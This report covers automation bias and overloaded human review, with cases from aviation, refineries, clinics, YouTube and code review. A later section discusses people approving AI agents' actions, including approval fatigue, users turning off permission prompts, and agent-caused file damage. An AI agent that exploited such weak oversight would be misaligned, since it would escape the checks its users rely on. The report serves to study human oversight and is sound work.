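Griffiths and colleagues did not vary the workload themselves, so a student who was losing track of the traffic might both have felt busier and missed more conflicts. In that case, easing the workload would help less than the figure suggests. Their earlier experiment, with 102 students and the more automated version, found no effect of workload. The new result is better for this purpose because the researchers also counted conflicts that students failed to resolve, but it needs another replication.

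Students whose automation resolved conflicts took 12.1 seconds longer to deal with the ones it missed than students whose automation only highlighted aircraft. The two groups did not differ significantly in how many of these they resolved.

When students trusted the automation more than they usually did, they were 1.36 times more likely to resolve a conflict it had missed, the opposite of what over-reliance would produce. In the earlier experiment, higher trust had gone with slower responses. The students may have trusted the automation more once they had learned which mistakes it made, which would also help them catch those mistakes.

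### How long drivers take

Researchers have measured takeover times most often in cars that drive themselves for part of a journey. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, a 2019 meta-analysis by Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, compared average times from 129 studies. Drivers took over sooner when the situation was more urgent, when they had already experienced a takeover in the experiment, and when the car alerted them with a sound or vibration instead of only a visual signal or none. They took longer if they were holding a device or looking at another task.

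Faster takeovers under urgency are consistent with the idea that an emergency leaves people less able to take over, because drivers who grab the wheel quickly do not necessarily drive well afterwards. Liang (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, cites the same meta-analysis for the finding that drivers with more time available generally take longer to resume control and perform better. For example, a driver who spends eight seconds checking her mirrors before steering has a slower takeover time than one who swerves after two seconds.

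The average takeover time can also hide the slowest drivers, who matter most. In the meta-analysis, the average and the spread of takeover times rose together, so conditions that slow the typical driver also make some drivers very slow. In *Transition from automated to manual driving*, a presentation of the results, Martens and Zhang (2020) warn that collisions are outliers in the distribution. If 95 out of 100 drivers take 2.7 seconds and the other five take 8.7, the average is 3 seconds. A car that gives 7 seconds' warning would then appear to leave plenty of time, but five drivers would take over too late.

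### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, ice crystals blocked the airspeed probes of Air France Flight 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. The autopilot disconnected at 02:10:05. The recording ends four minutes and 23 seconds later, when the aircraft hit the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board.

According to the 2012 final report by the BEA, France's accident investigation bureau, the pilot at the controls pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed from 35,000 feet to nearly 38,000, lost speed and stalled. The airspeed readings were valid again within about a minute. The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but neither pilot mentioned it.

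Landman and colleagues interpret the accident as a failure to reframe. The crew did not recognize the stall and may have thought that the aircraft was flying too fast, in which case raising the nose would make sense. The BEA found that the pilots had not trained for stalls at high altitude but were well aware of the dangers of flying too fast. It also found signs of severe stress. Landman and colleagues think the pilot's strong first control movements suggest that the disconnection startled him.

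The aircraft's own systems caused some of the confusion. When the measured speed became extremely low, the computers rejected the data that the stall warning depended on, and the warning stopped. Lowering the nose, the correct response, could set it off again. The flight director, which shows pilots where to point the aircraft, also disappeared and returned several times, and the BEA thought it might have led the pilot to believe that he should raise the nose. Even if he followed it, he may not have been over-relying in the strict sense, because he had little time to work out which instruments to trust.

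The crew had no explanation for the disconnection, little practice at flying by hand at that altitude, and only seconds to prepare, all problems that automation can cause. But the emergency did not make them rely more on automation. The autopilot was on because airliners normally cruise on autopilot, and it disconnected when the emergency began.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

In the 737 MAX accidents, the crews were flying by hand while an automated system, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), counteracted their inputs. MCAS lowered the nose when a sensor indicated that the aircraft was pitched too steeply into the oncoming air, and it relied on one sensor at a time. False readings set it off repeatedly on Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people.

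Boeing had assumed that pilots would quickly recognize the unwanted movement, counter it with the normal controls, and if necessary cut power to the motor causing it. In September 2019 the US National Transportation Safety Board criticized Boeing for testing this assumption in simulators that reproduced the movement but not the sensor fault behind it. On the real flights, the fault also set off the stick shaker and warnings that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The board found that the crews had not responded as Boeing assumed, and recommended that manufacturers allow for the effect of several alerts at once.

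A US House of Representatives committee reported in 2020 that federal guidance assumed pilots would respond within four seconds. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic. A safety margin has to cover slow responses, and this one came from a professional tester, though a single case can't show how pilots respond on average.

The Lion Air aircraft had the same fault the day before it crashed, but the crew flying it that day cut power to the motor and landed safely. They had a third pilot in the cockpit, who was not flying and could concentrate on the fault. Gardini, Chiavelli and colleagues (2022) analyse both flights using models of startle, surprise and automation bias. Because the aircraft and the fault were the same, the comparison suggests that the third pilot may have helped, but the two crews also differed in other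 ways.

Flight 302 weakly suggests that people in trouble turn to automation. According to the Ethiopian investigators' preliminary report, the captain tried several times to engage the autopilot soon after take-off, while the stick shaker was active. It engaged, then disconnected about half a minute later. MCAS, which worked only with the autopilot off, then began lowering the nose. However, pilots commonly engage the autopilot early in a climb, so he may have been following his usual routine.

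### Does an emergency do both?

These cases raise the worry that an emergency makes people rely more on automation when they are least able to take over from it. The evidence for greater reliance depends on the kind of pressure. Busy Army aviators accepted more offers of automation, and people under time pressure sometimes followed an aid more, but experiments on threat gave conflicting results. These findings do not show that frightened operators will always hand their work to a machine.

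The evidence that emergencies impair takeover is somewhat stronger, though calling people "least able" to take over in an emergency overstates it. Airline pilots performed a procedure they had just practised less well when surprised, and students who felt busier than usual resolved fewer of the conflicts that the automation had missed. However, every pilot in the stall experiment recovered, and an earlier study of the same air traffic task found no effect of workload. The evidence about fear is again the weakest, because simulators rarely produce much of it.

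None of these experiments measured both effects in the same people. Griffiths and colleagues came closest, but their automation was always on, so students could not choose to rely on it more as they got busier. The two effects might also occur in different people. An operator who refuses the machine's help in an emergency stays more aware of the situation, but she may be too busy to act on what she knows.

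If both effects occur together, they multiply. Suppose an automated system fails in 2 cases out of 100. On a calm day, operators leave the task to it in 40 per cent of cases, and 20 per cent of those operators fail to take over in time. That gives 0.02 × 0.4 × 0.2, or 16 accidents in 10,000 cases. If an emergency doubles both percentages, the number rises to 64.

An emergency can also make the system more likely to fail, and if that chance doubles too, the number rises to 128. On Flight 447, the ice that gave the pilots false airspeeds also caused the autopilot to disconnect.

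## When decisions arrive faster than people can review them

Automation can produce decisions faster than people can review them even when it is working properly. The payments program worked normally throughout the reviewer's crisis, but she had only about fifteen seconds for each of the four hundred waiting transfers. Even a calm, alert and well-practised reviewer could not have opened every account at that pace.

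Review capacity is the number of decisions a staff can properly check in a given time. It depends on the number of reviewers and how long a proper check takes, so it stays the same when the number of decisions rises. A company can often double a program's output in a day but may need months to hire and train twice as many reviewers.

### Errors above capacity

Suppose four reviewers at the payments company each need five minutes to check a decision properly. Each can check 12 an hour, so the team can check 48. When the program makes 40 decisions an hour, the team can check them all. When it makes 400, the team can either check 48 of them properly, which is 12 per cent, or spend 36 seconds on each.

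Suppose also that 2 per cent of the program's decisions are wrong, a proper check catches 80 per cent of the errors, and the team checks a random selection when it can't check everything.

| Decisions an hour | 40 | 100 | 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Properly checked | 40 | 48 | 48 |
| Wrong | 0.8 | 2 | 8 |
| Wrong and caught | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Wrong and not caught | 0.16 | 1.23 | 7.23 |

Ten times as many decisions lead to 45 times as many uncaught errors. If N is the number of decisions an hour, K the team's capacity, e the error rate and d the share of errors that a check catches, the number of uncaught errors an hour above capacity is

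e × (N − d × K)

Each decision beyond the 48th therefore adds 0.02 uncaught errors on average, compared with 0.004 for each earlier one, even though the program is just as accurate and the reviewers check just as carefully.

Skimming all 400 decisions would catch more errors than checking 48 of them carefully if a 36-second look finds more than 9.6 per cent of the errors (80 per cent of 12 per cent). A reviewer could easily manage that if the payee's name reveals most errors, but not if a check means phoning the customer. Choosing which decisions to check can help more. If half of the wrong decisions are among the 48 that look riskiest, the team would catch 3.2 errors an hour instead of 0.77. In a crisis, though, criminals may have found a way to make risky transfers look ordinary.

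### Delays below capacity

A team can fall behind even when it could handle the average load, because decisions arrive unevenly and some checks take longer than others. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, has a simple formula for the average time from a decision's arrival to the end of its check. It assumes random arrivals and variable checking times, and treats the four reviewers as a single fast one:

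average time = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)

| Arrivals an hour | 24 | 40 | 44 | 46 | 47 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average minutes until checked | 2.5 | 7.5 | 15 | 30 | 60 |

Suppose reviewers can check 48 decisions an hour. If volume rises by 15 per cent, from 40 decisions an hour to 46, the delay becomes four times as long. Reviewers can't use quiet periods to check decisions that haven't arrived yet, so they need spare capacity to clear the backlog from busy periods. At 40 an hour they can clear 8 waiting decisions an hour, but at 46 they can clear only 2.

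Four separate reviewers are slightly slower than the formula implies, because they can't split a five-minute check between them. A calculation that allows for this gives about 10 minutes at 40 decisions an hour and 32 minutes at 46.

An emergency usually brings a burst of decisions. If 120 arrive in one hour, a team that can review 48 an hour will still have 72 waiting when the hour ends. If arrivals then return to the usual 40 an hour, the team needs nine more hours to catch up. After any such burst, a team staffed for an average day will be behind for most of the day.

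### Queue, sample, skim or approve by default

An overloaded team can let decisions wait, check some of them, glance at all of them, or let the program's decisions take effect unless somebody objects. Many teams combine these responses, and each shows up differently in the records.

| Response | At 400 decisions an hour | Traces in the records |
|---|---|---|
| Queue | The backlog grows by 352 an hour | Longer gaps between a decision's arrival and its review |
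| Sample | 48 get a proper check and 352 get none | A smaller share of decisions with a review, but a steady time for each review |
| Skim | Each gets 36 seconds | A review for nearly every decision, but shorter reviews with fewer comments and rejections |
| Approve by default | Nearly all take effect without a check | Approvals that no person made, or that one person made in batches or seconds apart |

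Queueing lets reviewers check each decision thoroughly, but an eight-hour shift at this rate would leave 2,816 decisions waiting, about 59 hours of work for the team. That delay may be acceptable for tax refunds, but not for stopping a theft in progress. A company can also make refusal the default, but in this example that would hold up about 345 correct decisions every hour to stop seven wrong ones.

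Skimming is the hardest response to spot, because a team that skims can truthfully report that a person reviewed every decision. Sampling is the hardest to detect in an experiment on individuals, because each of the four reviewers, tested alone, would rely on the program no more than before, even though the company now follows it unchecked 88 per cent of the time. People may skim because they are short of attention, as in the workload experiments, but managers usually decide whether to sample or to approve by default.

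### Alarm floods

Chemical plant operators faced this problem decades ago. On 24 July 1994, an explosion and fires damaged the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. In the last 11 minutes before the explosion, two control-room operators received 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds. If they had divided the alarms evenly, each operator would have had less than five seconds to read an alarm, work out what it meant and act on it.

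The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, investigated the accident. Its report, *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, lists the excessive number of alarms as one reason the operators responded less effectively. The control panel also gave them no overview of the whole process, and the control system showed a valve as open when it was shut. An operator with more time might have noticed that other readings didn't fit an open valve. But HSE also blames poor maintenance, a modification nobody had properly assessed and attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down, so it's unclear from this accident how much the alarms alone contributed.

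In a plant, a single fault can set off dozens of alarms as its effects spread from one vessel to the next. The number of alarms therefore rises with the danger, and operators who easily keep up on ordinary days may get more alarms than they can handle in the first minutes of a serious accident.

### Alert fatigue in clinics and security teams

In medicine, "alert fatigue" means that staff respond to fewer alerts because they receive so many. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) tested two explanations for it in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*. Clinicians may be overloaded, with too little time or attention to tell useful alerts from useless ones, or they may become desensitized to an alert after seeing it repeatedly, even if they receive few others.

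The researchers analysed the records of 112 primary-care clinicians at a network of health centres in and around New York City, from 2010 to mid-2013. The typical clinician received more than 4,000 reminders a year about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and accepted 19 per cent of them. The typical clinician also received about 1,000 alerts a year about drug interactions and allergies, and accepted less than 1 per cent.

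The share of reminders that clinicians accepted was about 30 per cent lower for each extra reminder they received per visit. It was also about 10 per cent lower for every five-point rise in the percentage of reminders that repeated one they had already seen for the same patient that year. Clinicians who saw more patients did not accept a smaller share. Acceptance of newly introduced reminders did not decline steadily, which is evidence against desensitization.

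If an extra reminder causes the whole 30 per cent drop in acceptance, adding one can reduce the total number that clinicians accept. The typical clinician received 3.2 reminders per visit. With one more, the number accepted would change by a factor of 4.2 / 3.2 × 0.70, or about 0.92, so clinicians would accept about 8 per cent fewer reminders despite receiving more. But Ancker and colleagues compared clinicians with one another and did not vary the number of reminders, and clinicians who receive many may have sicker patients with more urgent needs.

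The workload finding is weaker than it looks. The researchers counted patients and visits per year, which is a poor measure of how rushed a clinician was when a reminder appeared. A clinician who works two days a week may see few patients in a year and still have no time between them. A dismissed reminder isn't necessarily an error either, since many reminders are irrelevant and a clinician may give the vaccine later without clicking "accept".

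Hospital staff interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* described quickly dismissing alerts that came at the wrong moment, such as when they had opened a patient's chart for something else. The review *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* found mainly negative effects in 30 of 48 studies of alerts from wearable monitors. Staff sometimes ignored alarms that could have meant a patient was getting worse, and in some studies they switched the alarms off.

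These clinicians relied on the machine less as it gave them more advice, whereas the overloaded payments team relies on its program more. In both cases people may be doing what takes the least effort. A doctor can dismiss a reminder with one click but may have to order a test to follow it, while the payments reviewer can accept a recommendation with one click but has to open an account to question it. If so, overload should reduce verification in both jobs, and reliance should rise or fall depending on which response is easiest.

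Analysts in security operations centres, who watch an organization's computers for signs of attack, receive a similarly large number of alerts. In *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences*, Malamas and Koutras (2026) had people sort simulated security alerts with an AI tool that was sometimes misleading. As the session went on, some participants decided faster and disagreed with the tool less often, moving towards accepting its recommendations almost automatically. Others, who saw misleading recommendations early on, kept checking and overriding the tool even after it began to perform well.

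Skimming would produce a log like this, but the experiment does not show that overload caused it. Malamas and Koutras did not compare a heavy flow of alerts with a light one, and people may also speed up with practice or because they have found the tool trustworthy. The explanation based on early errors is also uncertain, because the researchers write that all participants saw the same alerts in the same order, so it is unclear why only some of them met errors early.

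### YouTube without its reviewers

In March 2020, the COVID-19 pandemic kept YouTube's reviewers at home, and the company lost much of its review capacity within days. Its software normally flagged videos that might break the rules and sent them to people for a decision. On 16 March, YouTube (2020) announced that it would rely more on technology and might remove some videos that broke no rules.

YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) describes how the company chose between two ways of working with fewer reviewers. It could limit enforcement to what its remaining reviewers could handle, which would be accurate but leave more harmful videos online, or it could let its software remove more videos without human review, knowing that some of them would be harmless. It chose the second option, and for violent extremism and child safety it deliberately accepted lower accuracy.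 Removals in those areas more than tripled.

The effects on removals and appeals appear in figures from Tubefilter (2020), The Independent's *YouTube removes record number of videos as human moderators replaced by AI* and Google's *Transparency Report* (for an unspecified later quarter).

| | January to March 2020 | April to June 2020 | A later quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million | 9.5 million |
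| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 | 482,000 |
| Videos reinstated | 41,000 | 161,000 | 72,000 |
| Reinstated, as a share of appeals | 25% | 50% | 15% |
| Reinstated, as a share of removals | 0.7% | 1.4% | 0.8% |

Half of the people who appealed in the second quarter got their videos back, but the share of all removals that were wrong was probably lower. Uploaders appealed against fewer than 3 per cent of removals, and those whose videos had broken the rules were probably less likely to appeal. The last row is a better guide to the change, with known wrongful removals rising from 7 per 1,000 at the start of the year to 14 per 1,000 by the summer. These figures are minimums, because many people never appeal.

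Part of the rise could have other causes, such as changes in what people uploaded during lockdown. An appeal can also concern a video that YouTube removed in the previous quarter. Still, the company expected the errors. Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation* (2020) reports that it preferred removing too many videos to leaving more rule-breaking ones online.

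Nobody looked at many of the videos, so the greater reliance on automation here did not come from individual reviewers growing more trusting or careless. YouTube also moved some checking to after the decision by putting extra staff on appeals, and it mostly did not issue strikes, its formal penalties, for videos that no person had reviewed. Checking afterwards works for videos because the company can put them back. By September it was bringing more reviewers back to work, according to Tubefilter.

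### Code review at one company

AI programs that write software now create a similar gap without any emergency. Programmers submit a change as a "pull request", which a colleague usually reads before it becomes part of the shared code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer asked them in June 2025 to double their output with AI, and analyses 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

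The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early 2025 level, while the number of people reviewing them grew to 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle on average. The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share reviewed by an AI rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. The share on which a reviewer commented fell from 39 to 21 per cent.

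These percentages are easier to interpret as numbers of pull requests. For every 100 in early 2025, there were about 310 at the end.

| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approved by a person without comment | About 50 | About 150 |
| Not reviewed by any person | 11 | 99 |

Pull requests with comments rose from 39 to 65, but there were 1.5 times as many reviewers, so the number per reviewer rose by only about 11 per cent. He and colleagues found the same pattern directly. The median reviewer still wrote comments in about three reviews a month but approved twice as many changes without comment. Reviewers' capacity for this more thorough kind of review hardly changed, much as the arithmetic assumes.

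All four responses to overload appear in the data. People left a third of the changes to automated review and approved more of the others without comment. They also took longer to finish, with AI-written changes taking about 20 per cent longer to go from first human review to acceptance than other changes by the same developers. Late in the period, the company also let software approve some changes by itself.

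He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change declined slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Perhaps the AI reviewers caught many of the errors, in which case a person who approved without comment may have had nothing to add. But these measures miss defects that nobody has noticed yet, and a rise in harmless changes can hide a rise in bad ones. The findings are therefore stronger evidence against a sudden drop in quality than against a slow decline.

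The study also covers only one company, which had no limit on its spending on AI tools, and the researchers did not record how long reviewers spent reading. A silent approval may follow a careful reading, so the doubling of silent approvals suggests that reviewers skimmed but does not prove it.

### Approving an AI agent's actions

AI agents, programs that carry out a task in many steps, can run commands and change files on a person's computer. Some ask for permission first, so the user has a stream of small decisions to review. Anthropic, which makes the software-writing agent Claude Code, reports in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* that people who keep clicking "approve" eventually stop paying close attention.

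Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97 per cent of the agent's requests. This high rate alone is weak evidence of careless review, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9 per cent if only one command in a thousand were dangerous.

A test with known dangers is more informative. Hyrax reports in a blog post that testers in Anthropic's test blocked 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6 per cent. They blocked about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after at least 50 earlier requests. If the payments reviewers caught 13.6 per cent of errors instead of 80 per cent, about 0.69 errors an hour would get through at 40 decisions an hour, more than four times as many, even though the team would still check every decision.

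Fatigue may explain the fall from 17 to 5 per cent, but people who approve without reading get through requests faster, so they may make up more of those who reach the fiftieth request. Following the same people through a session would separate the two effects.

Anthropic's automated alternative, a program that decides which commands to block, caught 937 of the same 1,053. Anthropic sells the product that includes it. The program's rate of false alarms matters as much as its catch rate, because a program could catch every dangerous command by blocking everything. Hyrax also reports that users reject 39 per cent of the agent's plans, so they evidently don't accept whatever it proposes, though they may reject a plan because they have changed their minds rather than found a mistake.

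Some users stop reviewing altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of problems that agents caused with files. Weak user review contributed to 105 of them, and in 80 the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of approval requests in a session. In 31, the request did not include enough information for the user to judge it. For example, a request to run a setup script shows the script's name but not what the script will do. Because the study covers only reported problems, it can't show how often automatic approval causes harm.

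Interviews in *Let the Agent Do It* (2026) suggest that repeated approval of an agent's actions may come more from habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver than from growing trust. If so, approval counts alone are a poor measure of how much people trust the agent.

People also miss errors when they do check. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants completed programming tasks with an agent whose output was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken and sometimes subtly wrong. Participants who missed the subtle defects were often highly confident. Some made only general checks, some never produced evidence that could have exposed the defect, and some saw such evidence and misread it. More time for each decision would help only the people who knew what to look for.

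Developers often rely on quicker checks to keep up. Dhanorkar (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, found that some treat passing tests as a guarantee that an agent's code is correct. Automated tests take almost no human time, so they let developers check much more code for the errors the tests cover. They miss other errors, and an agent that has misunderstood the task may repeat the misunderstanding in the tests it writes.

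### Twenty seconds for a target

The shortest reported reviews come from war. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine that the Israeli military had used an AI system called Lavender to mark people in Gaza as suspected militants. An unnamed intelligence officer told Abraham that he had spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorizing an attack, mainly to confirm that the person was a man.

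The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It said its information systems were tools for analysts, who had to verify independently that each target met the legal definition. The two accounts conflict, but they also describe different parts of the process, since an analyst might have spent hours on a person before an officer spent 20 seconds on the approval. Timed records of both steps could settle how much checking took place.

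If the officer's account is accurate, his check could catch an error only when the system had marked a woman, and spending longer on the same check would not have shown him that a marked man was not a militant.

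## Training and design that keep people checking under pressure

Extra time helps only if people know which check would expose an error and still make it when they are hurried or frightened. Employers can try to teach this in advance, or buy machines that make checking easier. Few studies have tested either approach on people using an automated aid under stress, because research on stress seldom included an aid and methods for keeping people checking an aid were seldom tested under stress.

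### From phobias to control rooms

In the early 1970s the psychologist Donald Meichenbaum helped develop stress inoculation training, a treatment for phobias that therapists later used for pain and anger too. Patients learn what stress does to them, practise ways of coping, and then use them in situations increasingly like the one they fear.

Driskell and Johnston's *Stress Exposure Training* adapts this method for people who have to work under stress. The clinical version relied on a skilled therapist treating one person at a time, mainly to relieve anxiety, anger or depression. Employers have to train groups and care more about job performance. Ordinary practice may not be enough to improve performance under stress. Driskell and Johnston cite a 1984 experiment by Zakay and Wooler in which practice under normal conditions improved decisions under normal conditions, but not under time pressure.

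Stress exposure training has three phases: information, skills, and practice under increasing stress. The payments reviewer could go through them as follows.

She first learns why the training matters and what a crisis will be like. Her trainer tells her that her heart will pound, so that she isn't distracted by wondering what is wrong with her. He describes likely events, such as hundreds of transfers arriving at once and a manager interrupting with bad news. He also tells her to respond by looking at the payee's name before she accepts a recommendation to block. Inzana, Driskell and colleagues tested these three kinds of information in 1996 with a computer decision task. Under high stress, people who had received the information reported less anxiety and made fewer errors than people who had not.

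She should then practise checking the payee's name until it takes little thought. She should do this while answering the phone, because people who practise two tasks separately don't seem to get better at doing them together. She also needs to learn which transfers to check when she can't check them all.

Practising a skill well beyond the point of getting it right, called overlearning, makes the skill last. In one study, soldiers who had overlearned how to take apart and reassemble a machine gun made 65 per cent fewer errors eight weeks later than a control group. But overlearning can also make people repeat a response after it has stopped being correct. If the program is always right during the reviewer's drills, she mostly practises accepting its advice. Even a well-drilled check of the payee's name will stop working once criminals open accounts in the names of law firms.

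Finally, she practises under stress that increases in steps. She might start with a minute for each transfer in a quiet room, move to 30 seconds with the phone ringing, and finish with 15 seconds and four hundred transfers waiting. The early rounds must be manageable, because Keinan found in 1988 that stress training works only if trainees have some success during it.

### Does stress training work?

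*The Effect of Stress Inoculation Training on Anxiety and Performance* (Saunders, Driskell and colleagues, 1996) pooled 37 studies with 70 tests and 1,837 participants. Each study compared people who had stress inoculation training with a control group.

| Outcome | Correlation with training |
|---|---|
| Less anxiety about the particular task, such as a speech or an exam | 0.51 |
| Less anxiety in general at the time | 0.37 |
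| Better performance | 0.30 |

A correlation of 0.30 is roughly what researchers would find if 65 of 100 trained people did well, compared with 35 of 100 untrained people. That is a useful gain, but the training reduced anxiety more than it improved performance. Extra sessions reduced anxiety further but did not improve performance further. An employer who judges a course by how calm staff feel afterwards could therefore overestimate how much it improves their performance.

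Practising the skill helped much more than imagining it. The correlation with performance was 0.48 in studies where people acted out the stressful situation and 0.16 in studies where they only pictured it. The payments reviewer should therefore practise on simulated transfers, not just talk about them. However, only 11 of the tests measured performance, and only one of those took place outside a laboratory.

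*Pressure Training for Performance Domains*, a later meta-analysis covering sport, law enforcement and other fields, also found that practising under pressure improved performance, by about 0.67 standard deviations after the researchers removed an outlier. They still called for studies to test how long the benefit lasts and whether it appears in real life.

One experiment tested stress training outside the laboratory. In *Stress training improves performance during a stressful flight*, McClernon, McCauley and colleagues (2011) randomly assigned 30 people with no flying experience to either ordinary simulator lessons or lessons that added stress. The second group learned ways to cope with stress while enduring painfully cold water. Both groups then flew a stressful exercise in a real aircraft, and the stress-trained group flew more smoothly and got better ratings from instructors. The participants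 were novices, so the result is weaker evidence of how much experienced pilots would gain.

Real emergencies seldom match the ones people have practised. In *Does stress training generalize to novel settings?*, Driskell, Johnston and Salas (2001) tested whether training for one stressor and one task still helped when either changed, and reported that it did. This is encouraging for the reviewer, whose next crisis may involve a power cut instead of a theft. However, the new conditions in a laboratory are milder than those a real disaster can bring.

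### The Navy's programme after Vincennes

After the Vincennes shootdown, the US Navy began a research programme in 1990 called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS). Researchers had naval teams in simulated control rooms judge approaching aircraft from incomplete and ambiguous information. The book that came out of the programme includes a chapter by Driskell and Johnston on stress exposure training.

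Some of the training addressed problems that had appeared on Vincennes. Teams learned to pass on information before anyone asked for it, and leaders learned to give short, regular summaries of the situation. The researchers reported that this improved teamwork and decisions in stressful scenarios. The programme also produced experimental displays, including two that the crew of Vincennes did not have. One plotted an aircraft's past altitude, so that an officer could see at a glance whether it was climbing, and the other listed the evidence for and against each explanation of what the aircraft was doing.

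None of this research was designed to measure whether people check automated advice. Saunders and colleagues pooled measures of anxiety and performance, Driskell and colleagues measured how well people did their tasks, and the Navy researchers mostly assessed communication and decisions. A calm person may have more attention left for checking, but may also just follow the machine more smoothly. Stress training can also teach people to search less. Driskell and Johnston describe research suggesting that quicker, less analytic decision-making can work better when time is short, and they list decision-making among the skills a course might teach.

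### Letting people see the aid fail

In 2008, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey tested whether people would check an automated aid more if they had seen it make mistakes during training. They had 24 people use the aid to diagnose faults in a simulated life-support system. Those who had seen its mistakes checked its diagnoses more thoroughly, though still not completely. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, 21 per cent of all participants followed it, and most of those who did had not made the necessary checks.

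The second experiment by Manzey and colleagues tested how long the effect of one bad experience lasts. They gave 88 engineering students the most automated of the three aids from the first experiment. For half the students, the first diagnosis was wrong. All the students then received either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses, followed by a wrong one.

| | No earlier failure | One earlier failure |
|---|---|---|
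| Followed the final wrong diagnosis | 9 of 44 | 2 of 44 |
| Share of necessary readings checked (longer sessions only) | 92.0% | 97.4% |

Students who had seen the early failure trusted the aid less afterwards, and their trust took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover. Their checking stayed nearly complete throughout, even as their trust returned. A trainer therefore doesn't need to make staff permanently distrust a good program to keep them checking it.

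The difference in errors is less secure than the difference in checking, because it rests on 11 people. An exact test on the published counts gives a probability of about 5 per cent that so large a gap would arise by chance. The longest sessions lasted about two hours, so the experiment can't show whether a failure would still affect checking months later. The students had small side tasks that created some workload, but they faced no danger.

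Training also has to teach people to take in the information they open. Of the 11 students who followed the wrong advice, five had opened every reading they needed. When questioned immediately after the final diagnosis, four of those five could not correctly recall what they had seen. Three said that the nitrogen flow had been normal when it had been much too low. A trainer who checks only whether a reviewer opened an account would miss this problem. Asking the reviewer to name the payee would be a better test.

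### Warnings, responsibility and a second person

Warning people that an aid can fail would be easier than staging the failures. Skitka tried several kinds of warning in the flying experiment that compared students working alone with pairs. She told some students that they could check the aid's directives and others that they must. She told a third group that they must check, and also explained omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. Half of each group saw the word "Verify" beside every directive.

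The students who heard the explanation followed an average of 2.59 of the six false directives, compared with 3.31 for those told only that they must check and 3.84 for those told that they could check. Only the explanation made a reliable difference. The word "Verify" had no effect, perhaps because it appeared beside both good and bad advice and so gave the students no new information.

Even the explanation did not help students notice events that the aid failed to announce. A false directive points to a particular gauge, so a student who remembers the lesson knows where and when to look. To catch an unannounced event, the student has to keep checking all the gauges without a prompt, which takes attention away from steering.

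Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023), in *Check the box!*, compared a warning about errors with a reminder of responsibility. Their 93 participants, mostly psychology students, played the part of recruiters. For each of two jobs, they had up to ten minutes to choose five of ten applicants, using a dashboard that rated them but scored two unsuitable applicants too highly and one good applicant too low. One group learned that similar systems had made errors and that they should check all the relevant information. Another learned that European data protection law made them responsible for the decision and that they would have to explain their choices afterwards. A control group received only basic instructions.

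The warning increased some kinds of checking. In the first task, people who received it opened 15 detailed pages on average, compared with 8 in the control group. The reminder of responsibility made no significant difference. Neither message led people to choose better applicants, but all three groups already chose more than four of the five right ones on average, which left little room for improvement.

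People may also have checked the wrong place. The dashboard's errors showed up only in the applicants' profiles, but in the second task the significant increase in checking was in transcripts of the applicants' chatbot conversations. People who had received the warning also rated their own decisions more highly than the control group did, though their decisions were no better. A general warning may make people work harder and feel surer without making clear which check matters.

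Holding people responsible has worked better in other research. Kupfer and colleagues describe a flight-simulation study by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick in which people who were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions showed less automation bias. Kupfer and colleagues suggest that participants in experiments may expect to be evaluated anyway, so reminding them adds little. They also cite research in which people performed better when they were responsible for how they reached a decision, but not when they were responsible for its outcome.

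That distinction could matter a lot in a crisis. If a payments company disciplines staff who release a stolen transfer against the program's advice, but never those who block an honest one on its advice, the safest choice for a frightened reviewer is to agree with the program. Asking her which account details she looked at would reward her for checking, whatever she decided. This is an inference, since these experiments did not threaten anyone with serious consequences.

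Adding a second person did not help in Skitka's experiment, where pairs of students missed about as many of the six unannounced events as students who worked alone. Students missed 1.85 events on average, or about 31 per cent. If two people watched independently, both would miss the same event only about 10 per cent of the time (0.31 × 0.31), or 0.6 events out of six.

Her co-pilots had multiplications to do, which explains part of this. Another possible reason is social loafing, the tendency to try less hard when others share a task. Skitka cites a 1989 study by Harkins and Szymanski in which people watching for brief flashes on a screen made more than twice as many errors in groups of three as alone. A second person is likely to help more if she has a separate job and is free to do it, like the third pilot on the Lion Air flight that landed safely.

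### Displays that explain themselves

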